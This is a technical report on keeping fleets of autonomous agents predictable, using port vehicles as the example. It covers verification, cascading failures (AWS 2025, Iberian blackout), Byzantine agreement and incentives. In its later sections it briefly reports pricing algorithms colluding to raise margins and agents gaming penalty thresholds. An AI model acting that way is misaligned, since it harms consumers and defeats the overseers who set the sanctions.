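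Designers can shrink the problem by treating the vehicles as interchangeable and counting only how many are in each state. That leaves 1,001 cases to check for ten vehicles and 10,626 for twenty. This doesn't work if it matters which vehicle is blocking the gate.

### Simulation

An agent-based simulation runs a program for each unit and lets the units interact. *Agent Based Modeling the Emergent Behavior of a System of Systems* uses this approach because SysML, a language for drawing system designs, wasn't made to capture emergent behaviour. Simulation can handle far more units than an exhaustive check, but it samples only some of the possible histories. If 1,000 simulated days pass without gridlock, the true chance could still be as high as about 0.3% a day, or roughly one gridlock a year, at 95% confidence.

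Running a simulation more times won't reveal something its model leaves out. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) gives the example of a model that includes isolated machine failures but misses several machines failing together because they share a dependency. Physical details made the real Valenciennes assembly cell run more slowly than its simulation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a workshop report, calls this "reality gap" a major obstacle.

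Using language models to play the people or firms in a simulation adds another source of error. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) warns that these models are inconsistent and biased in social simulations, and favors simpler agents whose rules researchers can inspect.

### Contracts between units

Designers can also give each unit a contract that states what it assumes about the others and what it guarantees. For example, a quay might guarantee that each truck leaves within 30 minutes, assuming no more than 20 arrive an hour. The gate might guarantee that limit, assuming the quay clears each truck within 30 minutes. An engineer can then check the quay and gate separately and compare their contracts, without examining every combination of their states.

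These two contracts depend on each other, which is acceptable if both guarantees hold at the start and neither unit can break its own until after the other has broken one. Neither unit can then be the first to fail. This reasoning works for promises that something bad will never happen, but not for promises that something will eventually happen. For example, if two trucks each promise to move after the other has moved, both can keep their promise by standing still forever.

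Contracts can also leave out important details, such as timing. Twenty trucks an hour might mean one every three minutes or all 20 in the first five minutes, and the quay may be able to handle only the steady flow. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) describes the general problem that individually verified components can fail when combined because their assumptions, interfaces or constraints are incompatible.

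### Proofs about small cases

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a model of the system can't break a stated rule. Model checking, one form of it, searches all the model's possible states. This is often practical when the model has only a few units, and even a small model can reveal mistakes that random tests miss.

However, checking small cases can miss a problem that appears only in larger ones. Suppose every car at a crossroads must give way to a car on its right. With one, two or three cars, at least one has no car on its right and can go. With four, one on each road, every car has another on its right, so none can go. A designer who checked every case up to three cars would find no deadlock. *Asynchronous Networks* (2017) uses this kind of four-way stop as an example. The deadlock can occur in practice, even though four cars almost never arrive at exactly the same instant,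 because drivers judge arrival times only roughly.

A general proof can sometimes cover any number of units. One such proof shows that DaimlerChrysler's production line can't deadlock. It assumes that the line follows the modelled rules, and engineers still have to check this on the real equipment.

### Monitoring during operation

Monitoring can catch problems that earlier checks missed if it measures the right thing. An alarm that goes off when every vehicle stops will detect a deadlock but not a livelock, because vehicles in a livelock keep moving. The port also needs to count completed deliveries.

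Some monitors check each proposed action and block it if it would lead directly to danger. Joseph Sifakis (2026), in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems*, points out that such checks protect only the next step. A truck may make a series of individually safe moves into a narrow lane and have no safe move left when another vehicle enters. The planner has to look further ahead and allow for what other agents might do.

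### When nesting helps

A holarchy can make checking much easier. Take 100 vehicles with five states each, arranged in 20 groups of five. Each group has 3,125 joint states. Suppose each group's head can summarise it in five states. The 20 heads then form four groups of five, and four higher-level heads report to the top. Checking every group separately takes 75,625 cases:

- 20 groups of vehicles, with 3,125 cases each, make 62,500.
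- Four groups of heads, with 3,125 cases each, make 12,500.
- The top level has 5^4, or 625.

Without nesting, the vehicles have about 8 × 10^69 joint states.

The saving depends on each group's summary including everything about that group that can affect the others. It also requires the groups to interact only in ways that the next level's model includes. If two groups share a charging station that neither group's model includes, each may pass its own checks and still find the station full when both need it at the same time.

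LibreTexts' *War Stories* describes a computer network where such an interaction crossed two layers of the design. A message for everyone travelled up a tree of connections to the root, which sent it back down to all the computers. If someone disconnected a cable, the signal bounced off the loose end and looked like a new message travelling up. The root sent it down again, and the message kept circulating as fast as the network could carry it. The wiring caused the reflection and the message rules caused the rebroadcast, so engineers checking either layer alone could miss the problem. Designers can look for hidden links by listing everything the groups share, including power, radio channels, roads and software, but they may still miss some.

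### How far practice lags behind

Sifakis, who shared a Turing Award for developing model checking, concludes that comprehensive formal validation of autonomous multi-agent systems is not currently feasible. He expects the whole system to have undesirable emergent properties even if each agent is safe on its own. His example is a fleet of robotaxis that blocked a crossroads for hours. He says the cars' individual route-planning software produced a jam that no car could resolve alone.

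Safety-critical systems may need failure rates of about 10^−8 per hour, according to Sifakis. Testing alone can hardly demonstrate that. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take about 300 million hours without a failure, or 34 years for 1,000 vehicles running day and night. If the software changed during that time, engineers would need to justify counting the earlier hours. Better automated proofs could reduce the need for testing, but someone would still have to specify what the vehicles may meet on the road and which outcomes are unacceptable.

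Sifakis also cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that companies will cancel more than 40% of projects using AI agents by the end of 2027. This is weaker evidence about predictability, because Gartner's reasons include rising costs and unclear business value.

Sifakis favours some hierarchy to manage the complexity of large systems, while individual agents and local groups keep their autonomy. This is close to a holarchy, though he doesn't test whether it would make a real fleet predictable. The hierarchy would help most if vehicles in different groups rarely met, but on city streets, cars from any group can arrive at the same crossroads.

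## How does one failure spread through connected systems?

When cars block one crossroads, the queue can reach back to the next one and block that too. A chain like this, in which one failure causes others, is a cascade. Failures spread through groups of machines by four main routes:

- **Overload.** A unit fails and its neighbours take over its work. If they were nearly full already, they fail too and pass on even more.
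- **Dependence.** A unit stops because something it needs has stopped. Every truck may be in working order, but none can enter the port if the gate computer is down.
- **Shared fault.** Identical units fail together because they all have the same defect. Nothing has to pass between them.
- **Conflicting recovery.** Attempts to repair the damage get in each other's way. Two dispatchers might both send a replacement for the same broken vehicle and leave another quay short.

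A defence against one way that failure spreads may do nothing against another. Spare trucks help with overload, for example, but they don't protect against a fault in software that every truck runs.

### Sharing the load

In this example, 20 machines are split into four groups of five. Each machine can handle 10 jobs an hour and is handling 8.5. The table shows what happens when a machine fails, under three rules for where its work goes.

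| Who takes over the work | One machine fails | A whole group fails |
|---|---|---|
| All the other machines | The other 19 rise to 8.95 and survive | The other 15 rise to 11.3, and everything fails |
| Only the failed machine's own group | The other four rise to 10.6 and fail, but the other 15 machines survive | The other 15 stay at 8.5 and survive |
| All the other machines, but none above 10 | The other 19 rise to 8.95 and survive | The other 15 rise to 10, and 20 jobs an hour go undone |

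When all machines share work, the system can survive a few failures, but a larger loss can bring down every machine. A pool of 20 machines handling 170 jobs an hour can lose three, because the remaining 17 can just carry the load. If a fourth fails, the rest become overloaded and fail too. When machines share work only within closed groups, a single failure brings down its whole group but doesn't spread to the others.

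The third rule works better than the other two if machines can refuse work, as DaimlerChrysler's did when they stopped bidding for workpieces. When a power line goes out of service, its load shifts immediately to the remaining lines, which can't refuse it, so operators have to cut generation or disconnect customers instead.

ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's transmission grid operators, describes how a failure spread through a power grid in *4 July 2025 Grid Incident in the Czech Republic* (2026). A broken wire put a 400-kilovolt line out of service. Generation in one part of the grid then fell unexpectedly, and within a couple of minutes overloads were growing elsewhere on the grid.

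### Networks that depend on each other

The best-known model of the dependence route is by Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues (2010), in *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks*. Power stations need a communication network to control them, and the communication network needs electricity. In the model, each node of network A depends on one partner in network B, and the partner depends on it in return. The failure then goes back and forth:

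1. Some of A's nodes fail at random, and their partners in B fail with them.
2. The losses break A into separate clusters. The model assumes that only the largest cluster still works, so every node outside it fails, along with its partner.
3. These new losses break up B in the same way, which causes more failures in A.
4. The process repeats until what is left of both networks holds together.

Buldyrev and colleagues calculate that two large, coupled random networks whose nodes have k links on average both collapse completely if less than 2.4554/k of the nodes survive the first failure. The limit for a single network is 1/k. With an average of four links per node, a single network keeps a large working cluster until it has lost 75% of its nodes, whereas the coupled pair collapses at about 39%.

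The collapse is also sudden. By the same equations, about 37% of the nodes are still working at the end if 38% fail at first, but none are if 39% fail. A single network would still have 54% of its nodes connected after a 39% loss, and its working part would shrink gradually as the losses grew. In their 2009 draft, Buldyrev and colleagues add that the cascade takes more rounds the closer the initial loss is to the threshold. An operator might therefore see a long, slow decline just before everything fails.

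Well-connected nodes make a single network robust against random failures, but they give less protection when two networks depend on each other. A hub in one network can depend on a poorly connected node in the other, and the hub fails when that node does. The head of a large holon could fail the same way if it relied on one poorly connected server.

However, the model assumes worst-case dependence. A node stops as soon as it loses its partner, and a group cut off from the largest cluster stops too, even if everything inside it works. A holon is meant to keep working in both situations. Buldyrev and colleagues illustrate the model with maps of the Italian power and Internet networks involved in a 2003 blackout. They linked each Internet server to the nearest power station, so the maps show how such a cascade could spread, not which equipment actually depended on which.

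Later work has weakened the general conclusion that coupling makes networks fragile. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin, cited in *Modeling and Analysis of Cascading Failures in Interdependent Cyber-Physical Systems* (2018), found that the collapse becomes gradual when coupling is weaker. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, explains that coupling a grid to a control network helps if a power station can run without its control node, and hurts if it can't. Local control and backup power therefore make the pair more robust. *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency* (2014) found that making infrastructure networks more interdependent can reduce the risk of cascading failure.

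Judging a grid only by its map of connections can also mislead. *Robustness of Interdependent Networks* (2013) points out that real power and communication networks aren't random. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (2010) compared the size of simulated blackouts with two measures based only on links and found only a mild correlation in individual simulations. Parandehgheibi, Modiano and Hay (2014), in *Mitigating Cascading Failures in Interdependent Power Grids and Communication Networks*, also consider the power flow equations essential. The model's exact thresholds are therefore of little use to a grid engineer, though the danger it shows in mutual dependence is real.

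### How many links are best?

In *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011) modelled load as grains of sand that land on nodes at random. When a node holds as many grains as it has links, it is overloaded and topples, sending one grain to each neighbour, which may topple in turn. A small fraction of grains disappears on the way.

In one study of two connected random networks with 2,000 nodes each, raising the share of nodes with a link to the other network from 0.1% to about 7.5% cut the chance of a cascade through more than half of a given network by 70%. The other network usually absorbed the load it received. Above about 7.5%, large cascades became more common again because more of them came in from the other network. Each new link also let the nodes hold more load, which could then feed a cascade.

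The owners of two connected networks may want different numbers of links between them. When nodes had three internal links in one network and four in the other, the weaker network did best with about 5% of its nodes linked to the other, and the stronger one with about 30%. Counting both networks together, the largest cascades grew with every link added between them. This was mostly due to the extra load, since the effect nearly vanished when Brummitt and colleagues redirected existing links instead of adding new ones. Each owner in a system of systems could therefore add links to reduce its own risk and still increase the risk to the whole.

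Adding links also makes small cascades more common, so an owner who mainly wants to avoid them would choose isolation and accept a higher risk of disaster.

Brummitt and colleagues got similar results for individual networks using the layouts of two real grids in the southeastern United States, connected by eight lines. But they acknowledge that their sandpile model doesn't follow the laws of electricity. The model supports the general point that the best number of links may be above zero and below the maximum, but a grid owner can't use it to find that number.

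### Amazon, October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a fault at AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, made its DynamoDB database service unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* attributes the fault to a conflict between two programs that were each performing their normal tasks.

Customers find DynamoDB through DNS, the Internet's address directory. A program called the Planner regularly drew up a new list of addresses for the service. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, ran independently in separate zones and put the lists into the directory, so that the work would continue if one copy failed. That night:

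1. The first Enactor checked that its list was newer than the one in use, and began to apply it. It then met unusually long delays.
2. The Planner went on producing newer lists. The second Enactor quickly applied one of these and started deleting lists that were many versions old.
3. The first Enactor finally reached DynamoDB's main address. Its check was out of date by now, so it replaced the new list with its old one.
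4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted the old list, which was now the live one. The main address led nowhere, and the inconsistent records prevented all the Enactors from repairing it.

Staff had to step in and restored the directory after two hours and 37 minutes. The whole disruption lasted 14 and a half hours, so most of it came after the original fault was gone.

Much of the rest was a failed recovery. AWS rents out virtual servers, and a management system has to check in with the physical machines behind them every few minutes. These checks needed the DynamoDB database, so while it was down the system gradually lost its registrations of the machines. When the database came back, the system tried to register so many machines that its attempts expired before they finished, and each expired attempt went back into the queue. Suppose a manager can process 100 registrations a minute, and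 each attempt expires after five minutes. If it works on 2,000 at once, each takes 20 minutes and none ever succeeds. If it takes them 400 at a time, each batch takes four minutes and all 2,000 are done in 20. AWS's engineers had no established procedure for this, but they eventually cleared the queues by limiting the incoming work and restarting parts of the system.

The backlog then delayed network settings for new servers. An automatic health check tested servers that didn't have their settings yet, and kept removing and restoring working equipment. The extra checks overloaded the checking system, which led to more removals. Engineers ended this by switching off the automatic removals.

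The outage shows that redundancy protects against losing a unit but doesn't stop two working units from undoing each other's work. The Enactors were independent programs that wrote to the same record. Only one could update an address at a time, but nothing made an Enactor check again just before writing. A single Enactor would have avoided this conflict but created a single point of failure.

This failure is weak evidence against decentralised control in general, because one Planner drew up all the lists for the region, one company owned everything, and the Enactors didn't negotiate or choose among plans. But agents that share a booking diary could make the same mistake. An agent that checks a slot, gets delayed and then books it without checking again can overwrite another agent's booking.

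### Spain and Portugal, April 2025

At 12:33 on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) summarises the final report of an expert panel, which attributes the blackout to many interacting factors, with voltage control the central one.

An alternating-current grid carries reactive power, which does no useful work but affects the voltage. Absorbing reactive power lowers the voltage nearby, and producing it raises the voltage. Under Spanish rules, renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to the electricity they generated, whatever the voltage. If they generated less, they also absorbed less, and the voltage rose.

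The table combines the panel's own briefing, ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), with details from Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:22 | The grid oscillates twice. Operators damp the oscillations by cutting exports and reconnecting lines, which also raises the voltage. |
| 12:32:00 | Voltages start to rise quickly. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduce their output by about 500 megawatts. |
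| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects because of high voltage, taking 355 megawatts of generation with it. |
| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect (727 megawatts). |
| 12:33:17 | Plants in several provinces disconnect (928 megawatts). |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe. |
| 12:33:21 | The last alternating-current lines to neighbouring countries disconnect. |

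Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, explain why each disconnection led to the next. The plants behind the Granada transformer had been absorbing 165 megavars of reactive power. When they disconnected, the voltage rose at other plants, whose protective relays then disconnected them, raising the voltage further. This is similar to overload, except that the remaining plants face a surplus of reactive power instead of extra work. The 500-megawatt reduction had already removed about 100 megavars of absorption, if the plants ran at a typical ratio of reactive to real power.

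Just before the transformer disconnected, the voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid there was 417.9 kilovolts, within the 380–420 kilovolt range that most of Europe uses. Relays may measure voltage elsewhere, such as on the plant's side of a transformer, so an operator can't tell from the main grid's voltage how close a plant is to disconnecting. According to Digital Substation, a standard check that morning had also shown that the grid could survive the loss of any single component.

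Many plants disconnected for similar reasons, so this was partly a shared fault. Some had relays set to act below the required voltage or without the delay that would have let a brief peak pass. Data from two manufacturers also show rooftop solar systems disconnecting as the voltage rose. Spain allowed its grid to reach 435 kilovolts, but the rules required some generators to stay connected only up to that voltage, leaving almost no margin.

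The emergency plans automatically disconnected customers, as designed, but this didn't help because engineers had designed them mainly for a shortage of generation. Disconnecting customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded, which tends to raise the voltage further. Operators could have lowered the voltage with shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power. About 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32, but staff would have had to connect the rest by hand, and they didn't have time. They had disconnected some of the reactors only minutes earlier, when the oscillations had lowered the voltage.

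The Spanish grid lacked fast local control that served the whole system. Hundreds of plants protected themselves without accounting for the effect on the grid. The central grid operator had considerable authority, but its manual controls were too slow for a collapse that took less than half a minute after the Granada disconnection. The panel recommends that plants adjust their reactive power to the voltage they measure, and that reactors switch automatically. Both changes would put more decisions in local equipment, under rules set at a higher level, which is close to a holonic division of labour. Power Magazine reports that in the panel's simulations, larger reserves of reactive power could have prevented the cascade.

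Nobody compared the grid's existing control system with a holarchy, so the blackout doesn't show that a holarchy would have done better. It also isn't evidence that renewable energy or low inertia caused the collapse. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026) quotes the panel's finding that even much higher inertia, the steadying effect of heavy spinning generators, would not have kept Spain's grid synchronised with Europe's. WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026) notes that missing fault records left the causes of some disconnections unidentified, so those causes will probably stay unknown.

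### Which defences work?

*Isolation* limited the damage in both events. Once the lines to France had disconnected, the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance. AWS customers with copies of their data in other regions could still use them. But the AWS regions weren't completely isolated. Some customers of Redshift, an AWS data service, couldn't run queries in any region because the software looked up their user groups in Northern Virginia. Boundaries like these work best where the parts interact little, as in Simon's nearly decomposable systems.

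Isolating a group also cuts it off from help. After the Iberian blackout, several Spanish regions tried to restart on their own and failed, and operators had to restore them from neighbouring areas. France and Morocco also supplied power for the restart. But ENTSO-E's chair said that doubling Spain's and Portugal's links to other countries would not have prevented the blackout, according to The Sun Malaysia's *Iberian blackout first known caused by excessive voltage, report says*.

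Units need less *spare capacity* when they share it. In the 20-machine example, adding two machines would let the full pool survive the loss of any five. Closed groups would need four extra machines, one per group, to survive losing one machine each. But spare capacity tends to fill with new work, as in Brummitt and colleagues' model. It also has to be available in time, and the unused 42% of Spain's reactor capacity was not.

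*Diversity* is the main defence against shared faults. If all 20 machines run the same program and it has a 1% chance of failing on any day, all 20 stop on one day in 100. If half run a second program with the same failure rate, and the two fail independently, both fail on only one day in 10,000. But one or the other fails on about two days in 100, and the remaining ten machines can't take over without doubling their load. A diverse system therefore needs spare capacity or a way to refuse work.

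Where the different programs run also matters. Suppose there are four programs for the four closed groups. If each group has its own program, a bad one stops five machines. If every group runs a mix of all four, a bad program removes at least one machine from each group, the others in the group overload, and all 20 fail. In a holarchy, mixing programs within each group keeps a quay from losing all its vehicles at once only if each group can survive losing the vehicles that run any one program.

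*Fallback modes* let a unit continue when something it depends on fails, but they need to handle invalid responses as well as missing ones. Virtual servers that were already running at AWS kept working without their management system. AWS's customer support site moved to another region as planned, and its designers had arranged for it to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. The system returned invalid responses instead, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

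In Spain, the fallback spread the failure because each plant that disconnected to protect its equipment from high voltage raised the voltage for the others. Designers therefore have to consider what happens if every unit falls back at once. The panel wants small solar systems to stay connected through brief periods of high voltage, which gives other controls time to act. AWS is adding a limit on how much equipment a failed health check can remove.

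Parandehgheibi and colleagues propose a more coordinated response for a grid and its communication network. Their method first identifies the failures that are unavoidable because equipment has lost its connections. It then redistributes power so that every communication node still connected has enough and no line is overloaded. In many simulated cases, it came close to the best possible result. But it needs up-to-date information about both networks, which may be hard to get during a cascade.

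*Staged recovery* limits how fast units come back. It worked at AWS once engineers slowed incoming requests, and AWS now plans to set such limits automatically based on queue length. On a restarting grid, solar panels that reconnect too early can cause a small working area to collapse again. During the blackout, telephone failures at some Spanish and Portuguese power companies slowed the restart, so the panel recommends at least 24 hours of backup for telephone systems. It also recommends realistic restart tests every three years.

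A port that stops its vehicles by letting their permissions expire would need a similar plan. When the port restarted, all 1,000 vehicles would request new permissions at once, and it would have to answer the requests in batches.

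## What happens when some agents are faulty, dishonest or self-interested?

A vehicle might promise to join a platoon at 10:00 and not turn up. Its radio may have failed, its owner may have lied about when it was free, or it may have taken a better-paid job. The platoon can't tell which. Schillo and Fischer's definition of a holon assumes that members keep their commitments. Schillo and Fischer suggest only that sanctions could be based on these commitments, since the agents state them explicitly.

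Faults, dishonesty and self-interest need different remedies. Spare vehicles can replace broken ones, but they don't stop an owner from lying. Voting and averaging can protect a group against a few bad members whatever their reasons. Payments and penalties work only on agents, or owners, that respond to them, so they can't fix a broken radio.

### Units that contradict themselves

A unit that stops is fairly easy to deal with, but one that gives different information to different units is much harder. Computer scientists call the second kind of failure a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals around a city trying to agree on a plan although some of them are traitors. The fault can also be accidental, as when one processor reads a weak electrical signal as 0 and another reads it as 1.

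Say two vehicles, v1 and v2, carry one long load between them, and a dispatcher d tells both to go or to stop. Honest vehicles must always do the same thing, and if d is honest, they must do what d ordered. The vehicles compare the orders they received, but three units can't manage this if one of them may be faulty:

1. Suppose d is honest and orders both vehicles to go, but v2 is faulty and tells v1 that its order was to stop. Since d is honest, v1 has to go.
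2. Now suppose d is faulty and tells v1 to go and v2 to stop. The honest v2 reports its order truthfully. v1 has received exactly the same messages as before, so it goes.
3. By the same reasoning, v2 has to obey its own order and stop. The two honest vehicles do different things and drop the load.

A third vehicle, v3, solves the problem. Each vehicle forwards d's order to the other two and follows the majority of the three orders it has received. If v3 is faulty, v1 and v2 still each have two true copies of the order. If d is faulty, all the vehicles are honest, so they compare the same three orders and reach the same answer.

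In general, it takes at least 3f + 1 units to tolerate f faulty ones. Three units can't tolerate one fault, and it follows that six can't tolerate two. If six could, then three machines could each run the programs of two of the six units. One faulty machine would corrupt only two programs, which the six-unit method could tolerate, so three machines would be able to tolerate one fault, which is impossible.

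The number of messages in Lamport and colleagues' method grows quickly. An order takes nine messages with four units, but 156 with seven units and up to two faults. Requiring only approximate agreement, such as units starting within ten minutes of each other, doesn't reduce the number of units needed.

Unforgeable signatures do reduce the number of units needed. If d signs its orders, v1 and v2 can show each other what they received, see that d signed two contradictory orders, and both stop. Three units are then enough. Lamport's note on an earlier paper, *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, gives 2f + 1 as the number of units needed with signatures, which is also the total needed for honest units to outvote f faulty ones.

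These methods make the honest units agree on information but can't guarantee that it is correct. If d's only camera is faulty, every vehicle will act on the same bad data.

According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* (2022), reliable communication despite f dishonest units also requires 2f + 1 separate paths between any two units, so that honest paths outnumber dishonest ones. In a strict holarchy, the only path between vehicles on different quays runs through the heads. Without signatures, one dishonest head can change any message that passes through it.

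### Averaging with a liar in the group

Ordinary averaging with neighbours does not protect against bad members. The three machines in the earlier line had 0, 3 and 9 hours of work, with a mean of 4. If the third machine keeps reporting 9 whatever its neighbour reports, the other two end up at 9 instead of 4.

In resilient averaging, each unit ignores extreme values. The version in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches* works like this:

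1. Each unit ranks the values it receives from its neighbours.
2. It discards the f highest values above its own, or all of them if there are fewer than f. It does the same with the lowest values below its own.
3. It averages what is left with its own value.

The honest units are certain to agree on a value within the range of their own starting values if each has at most f misbehaving neighbours and the network is (2f + 1)-robust. *Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) defines a network as r-robust if, for any two non-empty, non-overlapping groups of units, at least one group contains a unit with r or more neighbours outside that group.

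To tolerate one bad neighbour, the network has to be 3-robust. Four units that are all linked to one another don't qualify, because if they split into pairs, each unit has only two neighbours outside its pair. Five fully linked units do, which is one more than the classical bound of four. But each unit needs to know only its own neighbours and do simple arithmetic, whereas the classical methods require it to know the whole network.

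Zhang and colleagues give an example that shows a problem for nested designs. Say two quays have ten vehicles each, and every vehicle is linked to the nine others on its quay and to one on the other quay. The first quay's vehicles propose a speed of 20 km/h and the second's propose 10 km/h. With f = 1, each vehicle receives exactly one value that differs from its own and discards it. The quays never agree, even though every vehicle is honest and the network would have to lose ten vehicles before it split in two.

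A holarchy consists of dense groups with few links between them. The weak links that make Simon's near-decomposable systems easy to manage also make honest information from outside a group look like a fault. If only the heads communicate across groups, the network is just 1-robust, which is too low to guarantee agreement when an agent has even one bad neighbour.

A designer can add links between groups, and the links need not follow a regular pattern. Zhang and colleagues show that in large networks with random links, robustness appears at about the same density of links as ordinary connectivity. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) lets units relay values over several steps, which allows sparser networks, and *Construction of the Sparsest Maximally r-Robust Graphs* (2024) looks for designs with the fewest links. Zhang and colleagues also prove that checking whether an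 existing network is robust is coNP-complete, which means that no known method is fast for every large network.

The rule can also cause the group to ignore an honest unit. Suppose ten machines are all linked, nine have no work, and one has 20 hours. With f = 1, the nine ignore the busy machine, whose estimate gradually falls to 0 to match theirs, although the true mean is 2. The rule also fails to detect a unit that gives a false starting value and then follows every instruction. The survey reports a proof that any method guaranteed to find the best overall answer when every unit is honest also lets a single dishonest unit steer the result without detection. Preventing this therefore means accepting some loss of accuracy.

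### Votes within votes

Nested voting can fail with fewer faulty units than a flat majority vote. In a flat vote among nine units, five must be faulty to overturn the result. If the same nine vote in three groups of three and the majority of groups decides, four faulty units are enough when two are in each of two groups.

If each unit independently gives a wrong answer 10% of the time, the flat vote is wrong about 0.09% of the time. A group of three is wrong 2.8% of the time, and the nested vote about 0.23%. Both votes are far more reliable than a single unit, so nesting does little harm when faults are random. Nesting is more dangerous when someone can choose which units to corrupt, and the danger grows with the number of levels.

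| Units | Faulty units needed, flat vote | Faulty units needed, nested vote | Messages, flat vote | Messages, nested vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 4 | 72 | 30 |
| 27 | 14 | 8 | 702 | 102 |
| 81 | 41 | 16 | 6,480 | 318 |

The message counts assume that each voter sends its vote to every other voter in its group, that one member passes the group's result up, and that the final result comes back down. A single vote counter could handle nine units with 16 messages, but every unit would have to trust it.

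The nested figures also hold only if each group's representative truthfully reports the group's result to the level above. If nobody checks, two lying representatives can overturn the vote of all nine units. *Tolerating Disasters with Hierarchical Consensus* (Yahyaoui, Bruneau-Queyreix and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem in ORION, a system for keeping identical records at several sites. A majority of the group must confirm what its representative reports, and the representatives rotate. Even if every representative is dishonest at some point, they can delay a decision but can't falsify it.

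ORION can run with three groups of four units. It tolerates one dishonest unit in each group and the loss of one whole group, so in the best case it survives with six of its twelve units lost or dishonest. A flat system of twelve units tolerates only three faults, but they can be in any three units, while ORION's limit is exceeded if two units in the same group are dishonest. Grouping makes sense if the main worry is a fire or blackout at one site, but it is a poor choice if an opponent can concentrate on a single group.

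In Yahyaoui and colleagues' own tests, ORION handled 20% more transactions than an earlier nested system, GeoBFT, with slightly longer delays. However, *The quest for scaling BFT Consensus through Tree-Based Vote Aggregation* (2021) reports that collecting votes through a tree adds steps, and that some earlier tree systems permanently lose the message savings of nesting once faults occur.

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry, Reliability, and Spacetime Dynamics of Hyper-Simplex Fractal Networks*, nest groups of units to any depth. The number of messages in their design grows in proportion to the number of units, while in a standard flat protocol it grows with the square of that number. But every unit above the bottom level is the only link to the group below it. In their three-level example with 155 units, losing one top-level unit cuts off 30 others. Giving each group a second connection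 avoids this but raises the maximum number of links per unit from 10 to 16.

### Honest but selfish

Agents that tell the truth and keep every promise can still produce a poor result. In a classic example from the economist Arthur Pigou, many trucks have to travel from a motorway to a port by one of two roads. The long road always takes one hour, and the short road takes x hours, where x is the share of trucks that use it.

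The short road never takes longer than the long one, so every selfish driver chooses it. Then x = 1, and everyone takes an hour. If a share x uses the short road and the rest use the long one, the average time is

x · x + (1 − x) · 1 = 1 − x + x²

The average time is lowest, at 0.75 hours, when x = ½, so that half the trucks take an hour and half take 30 minutes. Selfish choice gives an average of 1 hour, which is 4/3 as long.

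Better information wouldn't help, because every driver already knows how long both roads take. A driver who switches to the long road gains nothing and saves each of the others a tiny amount of time. The loss is larger if congestion builds more sharply. If the short road takes x¹⁰ hours, selfish drivers still average an hour, but the best split of drivers between the two roads averages about 17 minutes.

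A fleet with one owner can simply send half its trucks each way. Independent firms need a reason to use the long road.

### Payments, reputation and sanctions, and how agents game them

A toll can supply that reason. Suppose each hour a truck travels costs its firm €40, and the port charges €20 for the short road. When half the trucks use each road, both roads cost €40 per truck in time and tolls, so nobody gains by switching. The average journey falls to 45 minutes, but the firms are no better off until the port refunds the tolls, which comes to €10 per truck if shared equally.

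To set the toll, the port has to know what delay costs the firms, and a firm that wants a lower toll has a reason to understate that cost. Bidders can also collude against a seller. In the earlier auction for a machine's time, job B won and paid €1 because job A had bid €1. If A agrees to bid nothing, B pays nothing, and the two can split the €1 saved.

Pricing software may learn to keep prices high without any agreement. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that adopted such software. Margins rose by about 36% in local markets with two or three competitors, although the programs had no way to communicate with each other.

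*Reputation* gives agents a reason to behave well if they expect to trade again. It fails when an agent can gain more by cheating on a final job than by keeping its reputation. A haulier that delivers 50 loads worth €100 each and then disappears with one worth €20,000 has still delivered 98% of its loads. An agent with a bad record can return under a new name, or run many identities that praise one another. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could trace more than 1.5 million accounts on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, to about 17,000 people. Language models that summarise feedback tend to give praise too much weight, which makes false praise more effective.

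The obvious remedy is to tie each agent to an owner with a verified identity. Reid and colleagues find that the technical standards for this exist, but no widely trusted body issues the credentials. They know of no reputation system in use that both resists fake identities and corrects for the bias towards praise.

*Sanctions* have to outweigh the gain from cheating. If breaking a commitment saves €100 and others notice one time in ten, the fine must exceed €1,000. A fine that large is harsh when a truck breaks a commitment because its radio failed. Reid and colleagues point to research on shared resources such as fisheries, which people have sustained through monitoring, enforceable quotas and penalties that start small and rise with repeated offences. The limits have to apply to everyone, because an organisation that restrains only its own agents loses out to organisations that don't restrain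 theirs.

Agents can also game penalties. If they know the threshold for an automatic cut-off, they can stay just below it, so Reid and colleagues recommend keeping the threshold secret. But secrecy makes it harder for an honest member to contest a penalty. Where a single vote is enough to expel a member, a firm could use its vote to get rid of a rival.

### Responsibility across organisations

Dismissal does little to deter a program, so penalties have to fall on a person or an organisation. In a framework prepared for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues argue that each agent needs an identifiable party that is accountable for what the agent does. They distinguish three settings, which differ in how easily that party can be held to account. The port examples here are illustrations.

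| Setting | Port example | Who sets the rules | What an injured organisation can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One operator owns every vehicle | The operator | Correct its own agents |
| Federated governance | Shipping lines and hauliers sign a common agreement | The members, or a platform they all use | Use agreed disputes and cancellation procedures |
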